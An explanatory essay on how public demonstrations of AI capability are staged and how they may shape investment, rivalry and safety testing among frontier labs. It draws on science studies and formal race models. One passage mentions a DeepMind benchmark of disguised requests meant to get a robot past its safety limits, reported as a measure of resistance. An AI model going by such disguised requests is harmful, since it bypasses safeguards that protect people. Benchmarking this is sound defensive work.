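# How public demonstrations of AI capability shape lab incentives and racing

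## What a capability demonstration is and who watches it

A capability demonstration is a public showing of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, arranged wholly or partly by the system's maker. For example, a company may film a robot tidying a room, enter a program in a contest, announce a record score, or publish a proof that its model found. The practice is older than current AI. In *TECH*, a collection of essays on technology demonstrations, Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023) list Douglas Engelbart's 1968 presentation of interactive computing and Steve Jobs's 2007 introduction of the iPhone as landmarks of the practice. They also recall "Demo or die!", a slogan of the MIT Media Lab in the 1980s.

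The audience for such an event includes the company's investors, employees, customers, competitors and regulators. They respond with money, job applications, orders, competitive moves or new rules. The question is how these responses change what the company builds and measures, how much safety work it does, and how fast it and its rivals move.

### Demonstrations, tests and releases

Two robot events of November 2026 show how a demonstration differs from a test. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such a model turns camera images and instructions into movements. As a proof of concept, DeepMind worked with the robot maker Apptronik and with Mercedes-Benz to put Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany.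 The robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. One Gemini model tracked the workflow while the new one moved the arms and hands. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate but not the number of trials, the time each took or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) noted.

The missing number of trials matters because a 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would extend as low as about 80% for the smaller trial, but would run only from about 95% to 97% for the larger one. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, the model had improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost only a little performance when it moved to the real line.

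Two weeks later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and set ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, after which it kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. Each task had a stated condition for success. The coffee task, for instance, required at least 150 ml of water to pass through the dripper, with no more than 5% spilled. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with full success in 61 of its 100 episodes and a score of 71.0, which is higher because it includes credit for partial progress. Artificial Analysis also reported failures. In 90 attempts across all the models, only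 five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The 96% and the 61 in 100 can't be meaningfully compared, because the robots, the jobs and the control systems all differ. The important difference here is who chose what to measure and report. DeepMind and its partners picked the job, the place and the figure to publish. Artificial Analysis gave every model the same tasks under the same rule and published the failures along with the successes. It ran a test, which is a trial in which someone fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring in advance, and reports the result whatever it is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems, and a benchmark score is the number one system gets on it.

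Demonstrations can be informative too. The Apollo robots handled real brackets on working car production lines, whereas the humanoid in the test operated only in a simulator.

A release is different again, because it lets people use the system. Companies tend to do all of this at once, which is one reason people confuse the terms. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it released the model, listed its benchmark scores, and published videos of it formatting legal documents and navigating the website of the Texas motor vehicle department (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). By contrast, DeepMind gave only its robotics partners access to Gemini Robotics 2.5, so most people who read about the Mercedes-Benz trial could not try the model.

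A test run by an outside company can become a demonstration when the lab publicizes the result. In November 2026 the robotics company XDOF ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Ember-0, its fairly strict benchmark of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. The average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before, and the model managed to spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. OpenAI's account for developers then reposted the result, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly praised the model's robotics work, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

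Developers also test their own systems and publish unfavorable results. Anthropic reported that in its robot experiments, language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. Sometimes an outsider sets the challenge and companies attempt it. The subject of Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* devised tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, expecting some to require a sense of touch. Robots met the challenge within months using only cameras, and he conceded that he had "wildly underestimated" them.

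### The audiences

Eckel and colleagues observe that a technology demonstration gives very different groups a common frame of reference. The groups see the same event but have different decisions to make.

Most investors depend heavily on what a company chooses to show when they decide whether to invest in it and at what price. Mercedes-Benz had more evidence when it agreed in March 2025 to invest a sum in the low double-digit millions in Apptronik. heise online's *Humanoid robots* reports that Apptronik's machines had by then worked on trial in Mercedes-Benz plants for about a year. A demonstration can also change the price of companies that had no part in it. A Chinese commentary from October 2026, 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI*, argued that GPT-6 Astra's robot results could change how investors value start-ups that build specialised robot models, whose high prices had rested partly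 on scarcity.

Customers decide whether to buy, run a pilot or wait. Those with their own engineers can check a claim as soon as the model is released. 未尽研究 reports that a robotics team at the chipmaker Nvidia switched its software to Astra on the day of the release and that, according to the team's director, Jim Fan, its benchmark results rose overnight to about 99%. Customers without such a team have to rely on the seller's demonstration and perhaps a rival seller's response.

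A striking result gives researchers and engineers who are choosing an employer evidence about the colleagues, computers and problems they would find at the lab that produced it. Few people can train the largest models, so labs care a great deal about where those people choose to work.

Rival labs use a demonstration mostly to estimate where they stand, and they decide whether to speed up, imitate it or carry on as planned. Their estimate can change before the demonstration takes place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company will build a humanoid robot and has promised a demonstration in 2027, while Nvidia has announced a robot for the first quarter of that year. Competitors in robotics can already plan around both.

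Governments decide what to regulate, fund and buy, and whose advice to take. Members of the public decide whether to use or trust a system, and what they want their governments to do about it. They seldom read technical reports, so a single event can greatly influence their views. Eckel and colleagues credit one 2016 match of the board game Go with shaping public awareness of neural networks, the technique behind most current AI.

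### Why some demonstrations persuade more than others

That match was between AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Eckel and colleagues call it a demonstration "wrapped as a competition". Because it was a competition, the two sides agreed on the rules beforehand and played five games in front of a live audience, and DeepMind could not take back a move. AlphaGo won the match 4-1, and the audience saw its loss in the fourth game.

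Economists would call the match a costly signal: a display that persuades because a weaker competitor could not afford it or could not fake it. The condition fits on one line. Let *B* be what a lab gains if its audience believes the system is strong. The display separates strong labs from weak ones when

cost to a strong lab < *B* < cost to a weak lab.

A weak lab that enters a live match will very probably lose in public and can expect to be humiliated. An edited video is nearly as easy for a weak lab to make as for a strong one, because the weak lab needs only some extra takes. Suppose a program succeeds at a task one time in ten. A film crew that records twenty takes has an 88% chance of catching at least one success, and one is enough. If the same program played a five-game match against an opponent it beats one time in ten, it would win a majority of the games less than 1% of the time.

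Live events outside AI carry the same risk. At Tesla's 2019 Cybertruck presentation, a metal ball broke the supposedly bullet-proof glass in front of the audience.

Most AI demonstrations fall between the match and the video, and small disclosures shift them toward one or the other. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee posted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge that GPT-6 Astra had painted with a cheap robot arm, and it spread widely online. Williams adds that the good version came after five iterations. Similarly, DeepMind's launch of Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 drew attention for a humanoid that could walk across a room and tidy up. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* pointed out that the company's own figures showed robots that were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Readers who got as far as the figures could correct their impression,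 but it is hard to say how many did.

Even in a live match, the developer can choose many of the conditions, including the game, the date and the opponent. A demonstration that requires a lot of effort or risk is hard to fake, but it provides little evidence of anything beyond the ability on display. AlphaGo's victory, for example, showed that the program was superb at Go.

### Labs, races and safety documents

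The demonstrations that matter most here come from frontier labs, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also train large models and compete with these three. Which companies count as frontier labs depends on the latest models, so the list can change within a year.

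Frontier labs compete for customers and staff as other companies do. Competition becomes a race when the rewards for being first are large enough to give each competitor a reason to accept more risk to move faster. A lab bears some of that risk itself, such as when it borrows money to buy chips. People outside the industry worry about races because of the risk to others, such as when a lab shortens the testing of a model that could help an attacker break into computer systems.

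Labs publish two kinds of document about such dangers. A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab continues training or releases it. A system card is published with a particular model and reports its tests, including the safety tests. Outsiders can compare the findings in the card with the commitments the lab made earlier in its framework.

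Safety results also appear in launch announcements, where they are easier to misread. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind published a benchmark of several hundred prompts that disguise attempts to get around a robot's safety limits as ordinary requests. It reported that a model called Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, against 82% for an earlier robotics model. 凤凰网科技 noted that the 99.5% was the score for Argon, not for the robot model DeepMind was launching that day.

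### Four views and five disagreements

There are four main views of what demonstrations do to the labs that give them. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make, show and come to believe scientific and technical claims, regard a demonstration as staged persuasion that owes much of its effect to the maker's choice of task and setting. Theorists who model races mathematically argue that a demonstration changes how far ahead or behind each lab believes it is, which can lead labs to take more risk. A third view, from the economics of the industry, is that money and computing power set the pace and that the race would be much the same with fewer demonstrations. The labs themselves argue that they should show what their systems can do because governments and the public cannot prepare for abilities they have never seen.

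The four views disagree on five points:

1. Demonstrations may bring a lab money, talent and prestige that it would not otherwise have had, or they may only advertise a strength that investors and recruits were already paying for.
2. Rivals may change course after a demonstration, or they may go on with plans they settled long before, when they ordered their chips.
3. Labs may choose what to build and measure by what will impress an audience, or they may build what customers and researchers need and then look for something to show.
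4. The push to show results may take time and staff away from safety work, or the publicity may give labs a reason to do more of it.
5. A lab that holds back a demonstration may slow the race, or it may merely leave governments and the public less well informed while its rivals carry on.

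## The view that demonstrations are staged persuasion

STS scholars were studying demonstrations long before AI companies held launch events. Their best-known case is that of the natural philosopher Robert Boyle, who around 1660 used an air pump to draw most of the air out of a glass vessel and recorded what happened to the candles, birds and barometers inside. Very few people could repeat his work, because pumps were expensive and leaked. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer asked how his results still came to count as facts. In *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of their book *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), they argue that an experience became a matter of fact only if it could extend to many people, and in principle to everyone. Boyle therefore needed more witnesses than could attend in person.

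Shapin and Schaffer describe three "technologies" that Robert Boyle used. The material technology was the air pump, the literary technology was a style of writing that informed people who had not been present, and the social technology was a set of conventions about how experimenters should argue and whose word they should accept. In *Pump and Circumstance*, Shapin calls the effect of the writing "virtual witnessing", because Boyle's reports included enough circumstantial detail for readers to picture experiments they had not seen. Boyle also described failed trials, which gave readers a reason to trust him about the successful ones.

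The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that the Royal Society, where Boyle and his allies watched such experiments, did not admit everyone, so its members had in effect chosen their own witnesses. STS scholars still ask who attended a demonstration, who invited them and what they could check. By Boyle's standard, the success rate that DeepMind published for the robots in the Mercedes-Benz plants was poor virtual witnessing, because readers could not tell how many trials it was based on.

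### Two crashes in 1984

Shapin also noticed that seventeenth-century English writers distinguished "trying" an experiment from "showing" it. People tried experiments in fairly private places, where the apparatus might not work, and showed them in public once it did. Two centuries later, Michael Faraday did the same at the Royal Institution in London. He worked on an effect in the basement until he had mastered it, then showed it upstairs in the lecture theater.

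Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, apply this distinction to two events that millions of people saw on television in 1984. Collins had first analyzed them in a 1988 article, in which he called such events displays of virtuosity. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in steel containers called flasks, and the public was unhappy about it. In July 1984, in front of about 1,500 people, the board drove a diesel locomotive and three coaches at 100 miles per hour into a 47-ton flask with walls about 14 inches thick. Engineers had pressurized the flask to 100 pounds per square inch beforehand, and it lost only 0.26 pounds per square inch in the crash. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that anyone who still had doubts was "not going to be convinced by anything".

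Collins and Pinch report that engineers at the environmental group Greenpeace accepted that the flask had survived but objected to nearly everything else about the crash. The engineers claimed that most flasks in service had thinner walls with a lead lining, and that the board had broken flasks of that kind in less public trials. They also said that the locomotive had a softer nose than many others, and that the board had removed the wheels from the wagon under the flask so that they could not dig into the ground and hold it in place. The track ended at the flask, with only smooth earth beyond. The board had also not tried a fall from a high bridge onto rock. Collins and Pinch do not judge who was right, but they conclude that the crash was a superb demonstration of one flask's strength and a mediocre experiment on the safety of moving nuclear waste by rail, and that Marshall encouraged the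 public to take it for a good experiment.

The American crash misled its audience in the opposite direction. On 1 December 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720 full of dummies in the California desert. They wanted to demonstrate anti-misting kerosene, a jellified fuel that the British company ICI had developed to prevent the fires that usually follow a crash. Earlier tests with old aircraft on sleds had convinced all three organizations that it worked. But the remote pilot lost control, one wing hit first, and a metal cutter on the runway entered an engine that was still spinning. Viewers saw a fireball, and the popular newspapers dismissed the fuel.

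ICI's specialists, however, argued that the fireball had died out within seconds without entering the cabin, that some passengers would have had time to escape before a second fire destroyed the plane, and that 9,000 gallons of fuel never burned. The scientist who developed the additive recalled that the people standing near him had applauded. Television editors tended to cut straight from the fireball to the column of smoke because nothing spectacular happened in between, but that was when the passengers would have got out. Collins and Pinch argue that the demonstration became an experiment when it went wrong. The results were quite informative, though it took an expert to interpret them.

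They place demonstrations somewhere between experiments and displays, and in a display people accept some enhancement of the effect. Collins once watched a lecture on explosives in which a blast split a wooden stool in two. He inspected the stool afterward and found that somebody had broken it in advance and lightly patched it. No one would complain about this in a display, but it would be cheating in an experiment, so an audience that mistakes a display for an experiment is misled.

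Even use in the field may fail to settle an argument. *The Golem at Large*, by Collins and Pinch, traces estimates of how many Iraqi Scud missiles the American Patriot system destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War. Officials first reported a 100% success rate. After more careful inquiries by US government agencies, the number of Scuds that Patriot had confidently been shown to destroy fell to one in Saudi Arabia and maybe one in Israel, though the true number may be higher. Collins and Pinch use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to describe how technical matters look simpler to people further from them. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins adds that from far away a piece of work looks more decisively perfect "or wrong", so distance makes people more certain but not always more favorable.

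### What sellers and audiences get out of it

Technology companies have long treated giving demonstrations as a craft of its own. Wagner and Capucciati (1996) designed a demonstration for the software company SunSoft, which they describe in *Demo or Die* as "primarily a marketing tool, not a product". Lunenfeld (1998), who used to work at trade shows for the computer graphics industry, recalled the set routines that staff ran there in "demo-mode". He had "never felt as in control of a digital system" as when he was running them.

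Wally Smith interviewed experienced practitioners who demonstrated software to large organizations, and he called their work a "theatre of use". The demonstrator plays someone using the software on the job, so the audience sees a small drama about a workplace that does not exist yet. Buyers know they are watching a sales performance, but they can still learn from it, for example by noticing that their own staff would never work the way the demonstrator does.

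The sociologist Claude Rosental studied the audience for demonstrations as well as the demonstrations themselves. In the collection edited by Eckel and colleagues, he reports on a one-day investment summit in Jerusalem in 2020. The organizer, which he calls Promptinvest, selects start-ups and recruits others to co-invest in them. More than 23,000 people from 186 countries had registered, including 470 venture capitalists. One session was titled "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow", and the program advertised popcorn.

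A company founder used that session to present a Wi-Fi box that doubled as a radar. A young-looking actor playing an 80-year-old man called John walked to a sofa, sat down, got up again and fell over. A red dot followed him on one screen, and another screen showed an alert to his son and a call for an ambulance. This part took 3 minutes and 9 seconds of an almost 11-minute presentation, which was mostly slides and talk. The founder left out the details of how the radar worked because they were "a little bit too techy". The audience saw one fall, on a nearly bare stage, just after the founder had told them to expect an interesting event. The demonstration could not show how many falls the device misses or how often it calls an ambulance for someone who has only dropped heavily onto a sofa, and anybody choosing an alarm for an elderly parent would want to know both.

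Rosental calls this coordinated use of speech, gestures and devices "techno-rhetoric", but he is more interested in what the people in the hall did with the demonstrations. Potential investors used them to decide which start-ups to back. Journalists got attractive pictures and grounds for reporting that something had happened, and politicians could associate themselves with technological progress and prosperity. The organizers had arranged more than 1,000 one-to-one meetings in advance, and at the booths people exchanged contacts and ideas around the working devices. Rosental therefore argues that a demonstration is also an occasion for people to meet and do business, not only a proof, a tool of persuasion or a piece of theater. This complicates the idea of staged persuasion, because an investor may doubt much of what is shown and still find the event valuable for meeting the founder or seeing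 which companies excite other investors.

### The steps of staging

Staging covers the demonstrator's choices about the task, the setting, the number of attempts and what the audience sees. With an AI system, it begins with the task. The company looks for one that its system does well and that people find impressive, which often means one that would be hard for a person. Viewers then tend to assume that the system can do easier things too, which would be reasonable if it were a person but is often a mistake with a machine.

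The team then prepares by fitting the system and the setting to each other. It may map a route, fix the lighting, put hints in the prompts or train the model on the exact objects that will appear. IBM and Georgetown University prepared the vocabulary and the sentences when they showed a computer translating Russian in 1954.

Then the team selects its best attempt. A system with success rate *p* succeeds at least once in *n* independent attempts with probability

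1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A clip of a system succeeding at a task is weak evidence of its reliability if viewers don't know how many attempts were made. A system that succeeds one time in five has about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a system that succeeds 99 times in 100 is practically certain of one. If each system makes a single attempt that its maker has announced in advance, the reliable one is about five times as likely to succeed (99% against 20%), so viewers learn a lot from seeing a success. If each makes ten attempts in private, the reliable system is only about 1.1 times as likely to produce a good clip, and seeing one should hardly change a viewer's mind.

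Editing widens the gap further. Suppose a video shows the one-in-five system performing six tasks in a row. The chance of filming all six successfully in one continuous take is 1 in 15,625. If the crew can film each task ten times and join the best clips, the chance rises to about 51%, and with twenty attempts at each task it is about 93%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. More takes won't help a robot that always fails because of glare from a window, so the crew will have to prepare the room by closing the blinds. Editors can also cut out waiting time, so that a slow system looks fast.

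Finally, someone tells the audience what it has seen. Marshall did this when he presented the survival of one flask as proof that the flasks were safe. Narration takes almost no effort, and it can mislead even when all the footage is genuine.

### Gemini in 2023 and Tesla in 2016

On 6 December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a video in which a person appeared to chat with an AI system that watched their hands through a camera and replied at once. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported the next day that the conversation had not happened as shown. Google confirmed that it had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene the person silently makes three gestures and Gemini's voice identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. But according to Google's developer blog, the team had shown the model all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing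 and added the hint that it was a game.

Google's Gemini video followed most of these steps. Google prepared the prompts, edited out the delays, shortened the replies and had a voice read them aloud. It acknowledged the cuts in the video's description and published the prompts on launch day, though not where most viewers would look. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, defended the video as an illustration of what developers might build. That description would have been fair if viewers had known they were watching a theatre of use.

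Tesla's video of October 2016 involved more selection. It showed a Model X driving through the streets near the company's offices in Palo Alto, California, and Tesla wrote in the opening titles that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, described how the team had made the video in a 2022 deposition, which Reuters reported the following January. The car had followed a predetermined route using three-dimensional maps, which customers' cars did not use. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one car had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking itself. Elluswamy testified that Tesla had wanted to portray what it could build into the system, rather than what customers could get in 2016, but Tesla did not indicate this in the titles.

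A single sentence that misdescribes a real result can also be a form of staging. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that contained one. Weil deleted the post. This kind of literature search is difficult and useful, and OpenAI could have presented the result that way.

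### How a promise becomes a requirement

A demonstration also commits the people who give it. Such commitments are a theme of the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies that examines how predictions about a technology affect its development. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente traced how promises turn into requirements. Someone announces what a technology will be able to do. If managers and funders accept the claim, they write it into budgets and schedules, and it becomes a target for engineers. People then treat a shortfall as a failure to deliver, even if nobody knew at the start whether the target was achievable.

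Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. Chip companies came to plan around the forecast, partly because each expected its competitors to meet it, and their efforts helped make it come true.

Tesla made an unusually heavy commitment because it began selling a "Full Self-Driving" option in the same month it posted the video, so customers paid for something like the ability they had watched. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a drive across the United States without human control by the end of 2017, but Tesla missed the date. In January 2025 Musk conceded that the company would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the option. That June Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, with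 an employee in the front passenger seat.

Google took much less time to deliver what its video had shown. In May 2024 it demonstrated Project Astra, a prototype that could discuss live camera images, and this time Google said it had filmed in real time and in continuous takes. By the spring of 2025 people could do much the same thing on their phones.

It is hard to tell how much of this work the videos caused, because Google and Tesla both had strong commercial reasons to build these products anyway. But the videos gave outsiders a standard to hold the companies to, and Google's careful description of its filming in 2024 suggests that the criticism had affected the company.

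### When the ability is real

Google's experience is also a good argument against making too much of staging. Its December 2023 video was misleading, but the ability it portrayed existed within about a year and a half. A real result followed even sooner after OpenAI's embarrassment over the Erdős problems. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved one of them, number 728, more or less autonomously, and that as far as anyone knew the result was not already in the literature.

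Broader evidence from forecasting supports the same conclusion. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that most people had expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) were furthest off. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

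If demonstrations had generally fooled their audiences, we would expect the errors to be overestimates. The opposite pattern is a serious problem for anyone who reads the STS literature as a theory of hype. It is less of a problem for Collins, who claims that distant observers are too certain and describes a public that dismissed a promising fuel after a single crash. Todd also found that company leaders, who put on the demonstrations, had been slightly too optimistic but were closer to the truth than most of the people who discounted what they said. A viewer who had assumed that every impressive video since 2023 was a trick would have ended up with a less accurate picture of AI than one who had believed most of them.

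The objection that a demonstration shows only the best of many attempts is strong against a video of a robot or a self-driving car, but weak against a mathematical proof. A correct proof that a model finds on its tenth attempt is as good as one it finds on its first, provided that somebody can check it, and the nine failures only add to the cost of running the model. But a robot that drops an elderly person on nine attempts out of ten is useless, however good the tenth looks.

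The STS view applies even when the demonstrated ability is real, as the flask shows. Greenpeace never disputed that the flask had survived a collision at 100 miles per hour. The argument was about whether people should feel safe when nuclear waste passed through their town, which depended on other flasks, locomotives and kinds of accident. A genuine AI demonstration leaves similar questions open. People who have watched a system complete a day's work in one field do not know how often it fails, what the attempt cost, how it behaves on tasks its maker did not pick, or whether it is safe to leave unsupervised. The maker usually knows more about all of these and decides how much to disclose. A real success can even make these questions easier to overlook, because an audience that has verified the main claim has less reason to ask about the rest.

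## The view that demonstrations speed up races between labs

A lab knows how good its own unreleased models are but has to guess about everyone else's, so a competitor's demonstration can change its perceived lead, or how far ahead or behind it believes it is. Race theorists consider this dangerous because every lab divides its time, staff and computers between making a model more capable and making sure it is safe. A lab with a comfortable lead can spend a few more months testing without falling behind, but one that has just learned it is behind, or only weeks ahead, has a reason to cut the testing short.

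Suppose a lab plans to spend three months checking whether its new model could help someone attack a power grid, and believes that its nearest rival is a year away. If the rival then demonstrates a model that is almost as good, the lab could lose its lead by finishing the check, even though its own model is as dangerous as before.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal version of this argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise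 causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, so doing so is more tempting when the maximum capability, *µ*, is low. One point matters a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and very little if they range from 0 to 10.

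Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They consider three cases: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

The case in which everyone's capability is public is easy to work through for two teams. Let the leader be ahead by Δ. The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions, but if the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower has to go down to *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake when

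*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Less hostile teams can be more careful. With an enmity of 0.5, the same leads give safety levels of 0.8 and 0.4.

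Information about a rival's capability can increase the risk of disaster. If two teams know only their own capability, with *µ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, each team's equilibrium safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.8 expects to win, so it chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10% risk of disaster. But if its rival has a capability of 1.7 and both teams learn each other's capability, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead. It cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%.

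Information helps when the teams are weak but far apart. If their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the stronger one runs a 60% risk when it knows only its own capability, because it fears that its rival may be better. Once it sees that it leads by 0.6, it cuts the risk to 40%. Averaged over all possible pairs, the harm outweighs the benefit in this case, but the result depends on the numbers. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

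| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Labs have a fairly good idea of their own models' abilities, so a demonstration most closely matches the change from the middle column to the last one. This adds less than ten percentage points of risk for two hostile teams and almost nothing for five. For the less hostile teams in the bottom row, it makes a disaster less likely. In these results, the number of teams matters more than whether they know each other's abilities, although *Racing to the Precipice* is often remembered for the claim that information is dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that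 the number of competitors is important. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In their model, once there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

The largest increase in the top row, from 0% to 33%, happens when teams learn their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues reasoned that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work, so they could not tell how capable they were. A demonstration can remove some of that ignorance, even for labs that had no part in it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a similar effect in ordinary research, using Choi's model of a two-stage race in which nobody knows how difficult the early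 stage is. One firm's success in that stage always helps its rival, because the rival learns that the problem is easier than it might have been.

### When revealing capability lowers the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They study two states that are racing to build a dangerous military technology, and give each of them some chance of winning. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, then

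probability that state 1 wins = *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and 98% when *m* is 20.

When capabilities are revealed in this model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only if the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the two are equally risky when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because states gain so little from cutting precautions that even evenly matched ones are fairly careful.

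It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI labs is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into results. Training a larger language model fits that description reasonably well. But labs have often overtaken each other within months, and customers can switch to a better model, so a small, brief lead doesn't settle much. The labs' beliefs also matter. A lab whose leaders expect the first very powerful AI to settle everything will behave as if decisiveness were high, even if they are wrong.

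The same article illustrates the model with Cold War cases. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. After the launch he gave the American satellite program more urgency, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as two close competitors speeding up after a public demonstration. By contrast, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

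The Soviet Union also tried to discourage the United States by exaggerating. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would conclude they were too far behind to compete, but the United States built missiles as fast as it could. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

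These cases fit the model but can't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations and there are only one or two of each kind. The Sputnik launch and Khrushchev's boast also happened in the same month and involved the same two countries. The rocket that carried Sputnik was itself a long-range missile, so the genuine demonstration made the false claim more believable, and their effects are hard to separate.

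### Followers that speed up and followers that give up

Economists have long disagreed about whether the leader or its challengers will work harder in a technology race. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Jennifer Reinganum, 1983) gave a reason to expect more from the challengers. A dominant firm that invents a better product mostly replaces its own sales, whereas a challenger takes sales from somebody else. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Josh Lerner, 1997) found evidence of this in the disk drive industry, where firms that trailed the leader in storage density were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was.

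If AI works the same way, a lab that shows it is ahead will mostly push the labs behind it to work harder, though perhaps not those that are far behind. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) analyzes two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. In this model, a firm that learns of its rival's first breakthrough does less research if it has not yet made its own, because it is discouraged, and more if it has, because it realizes that the two are level.

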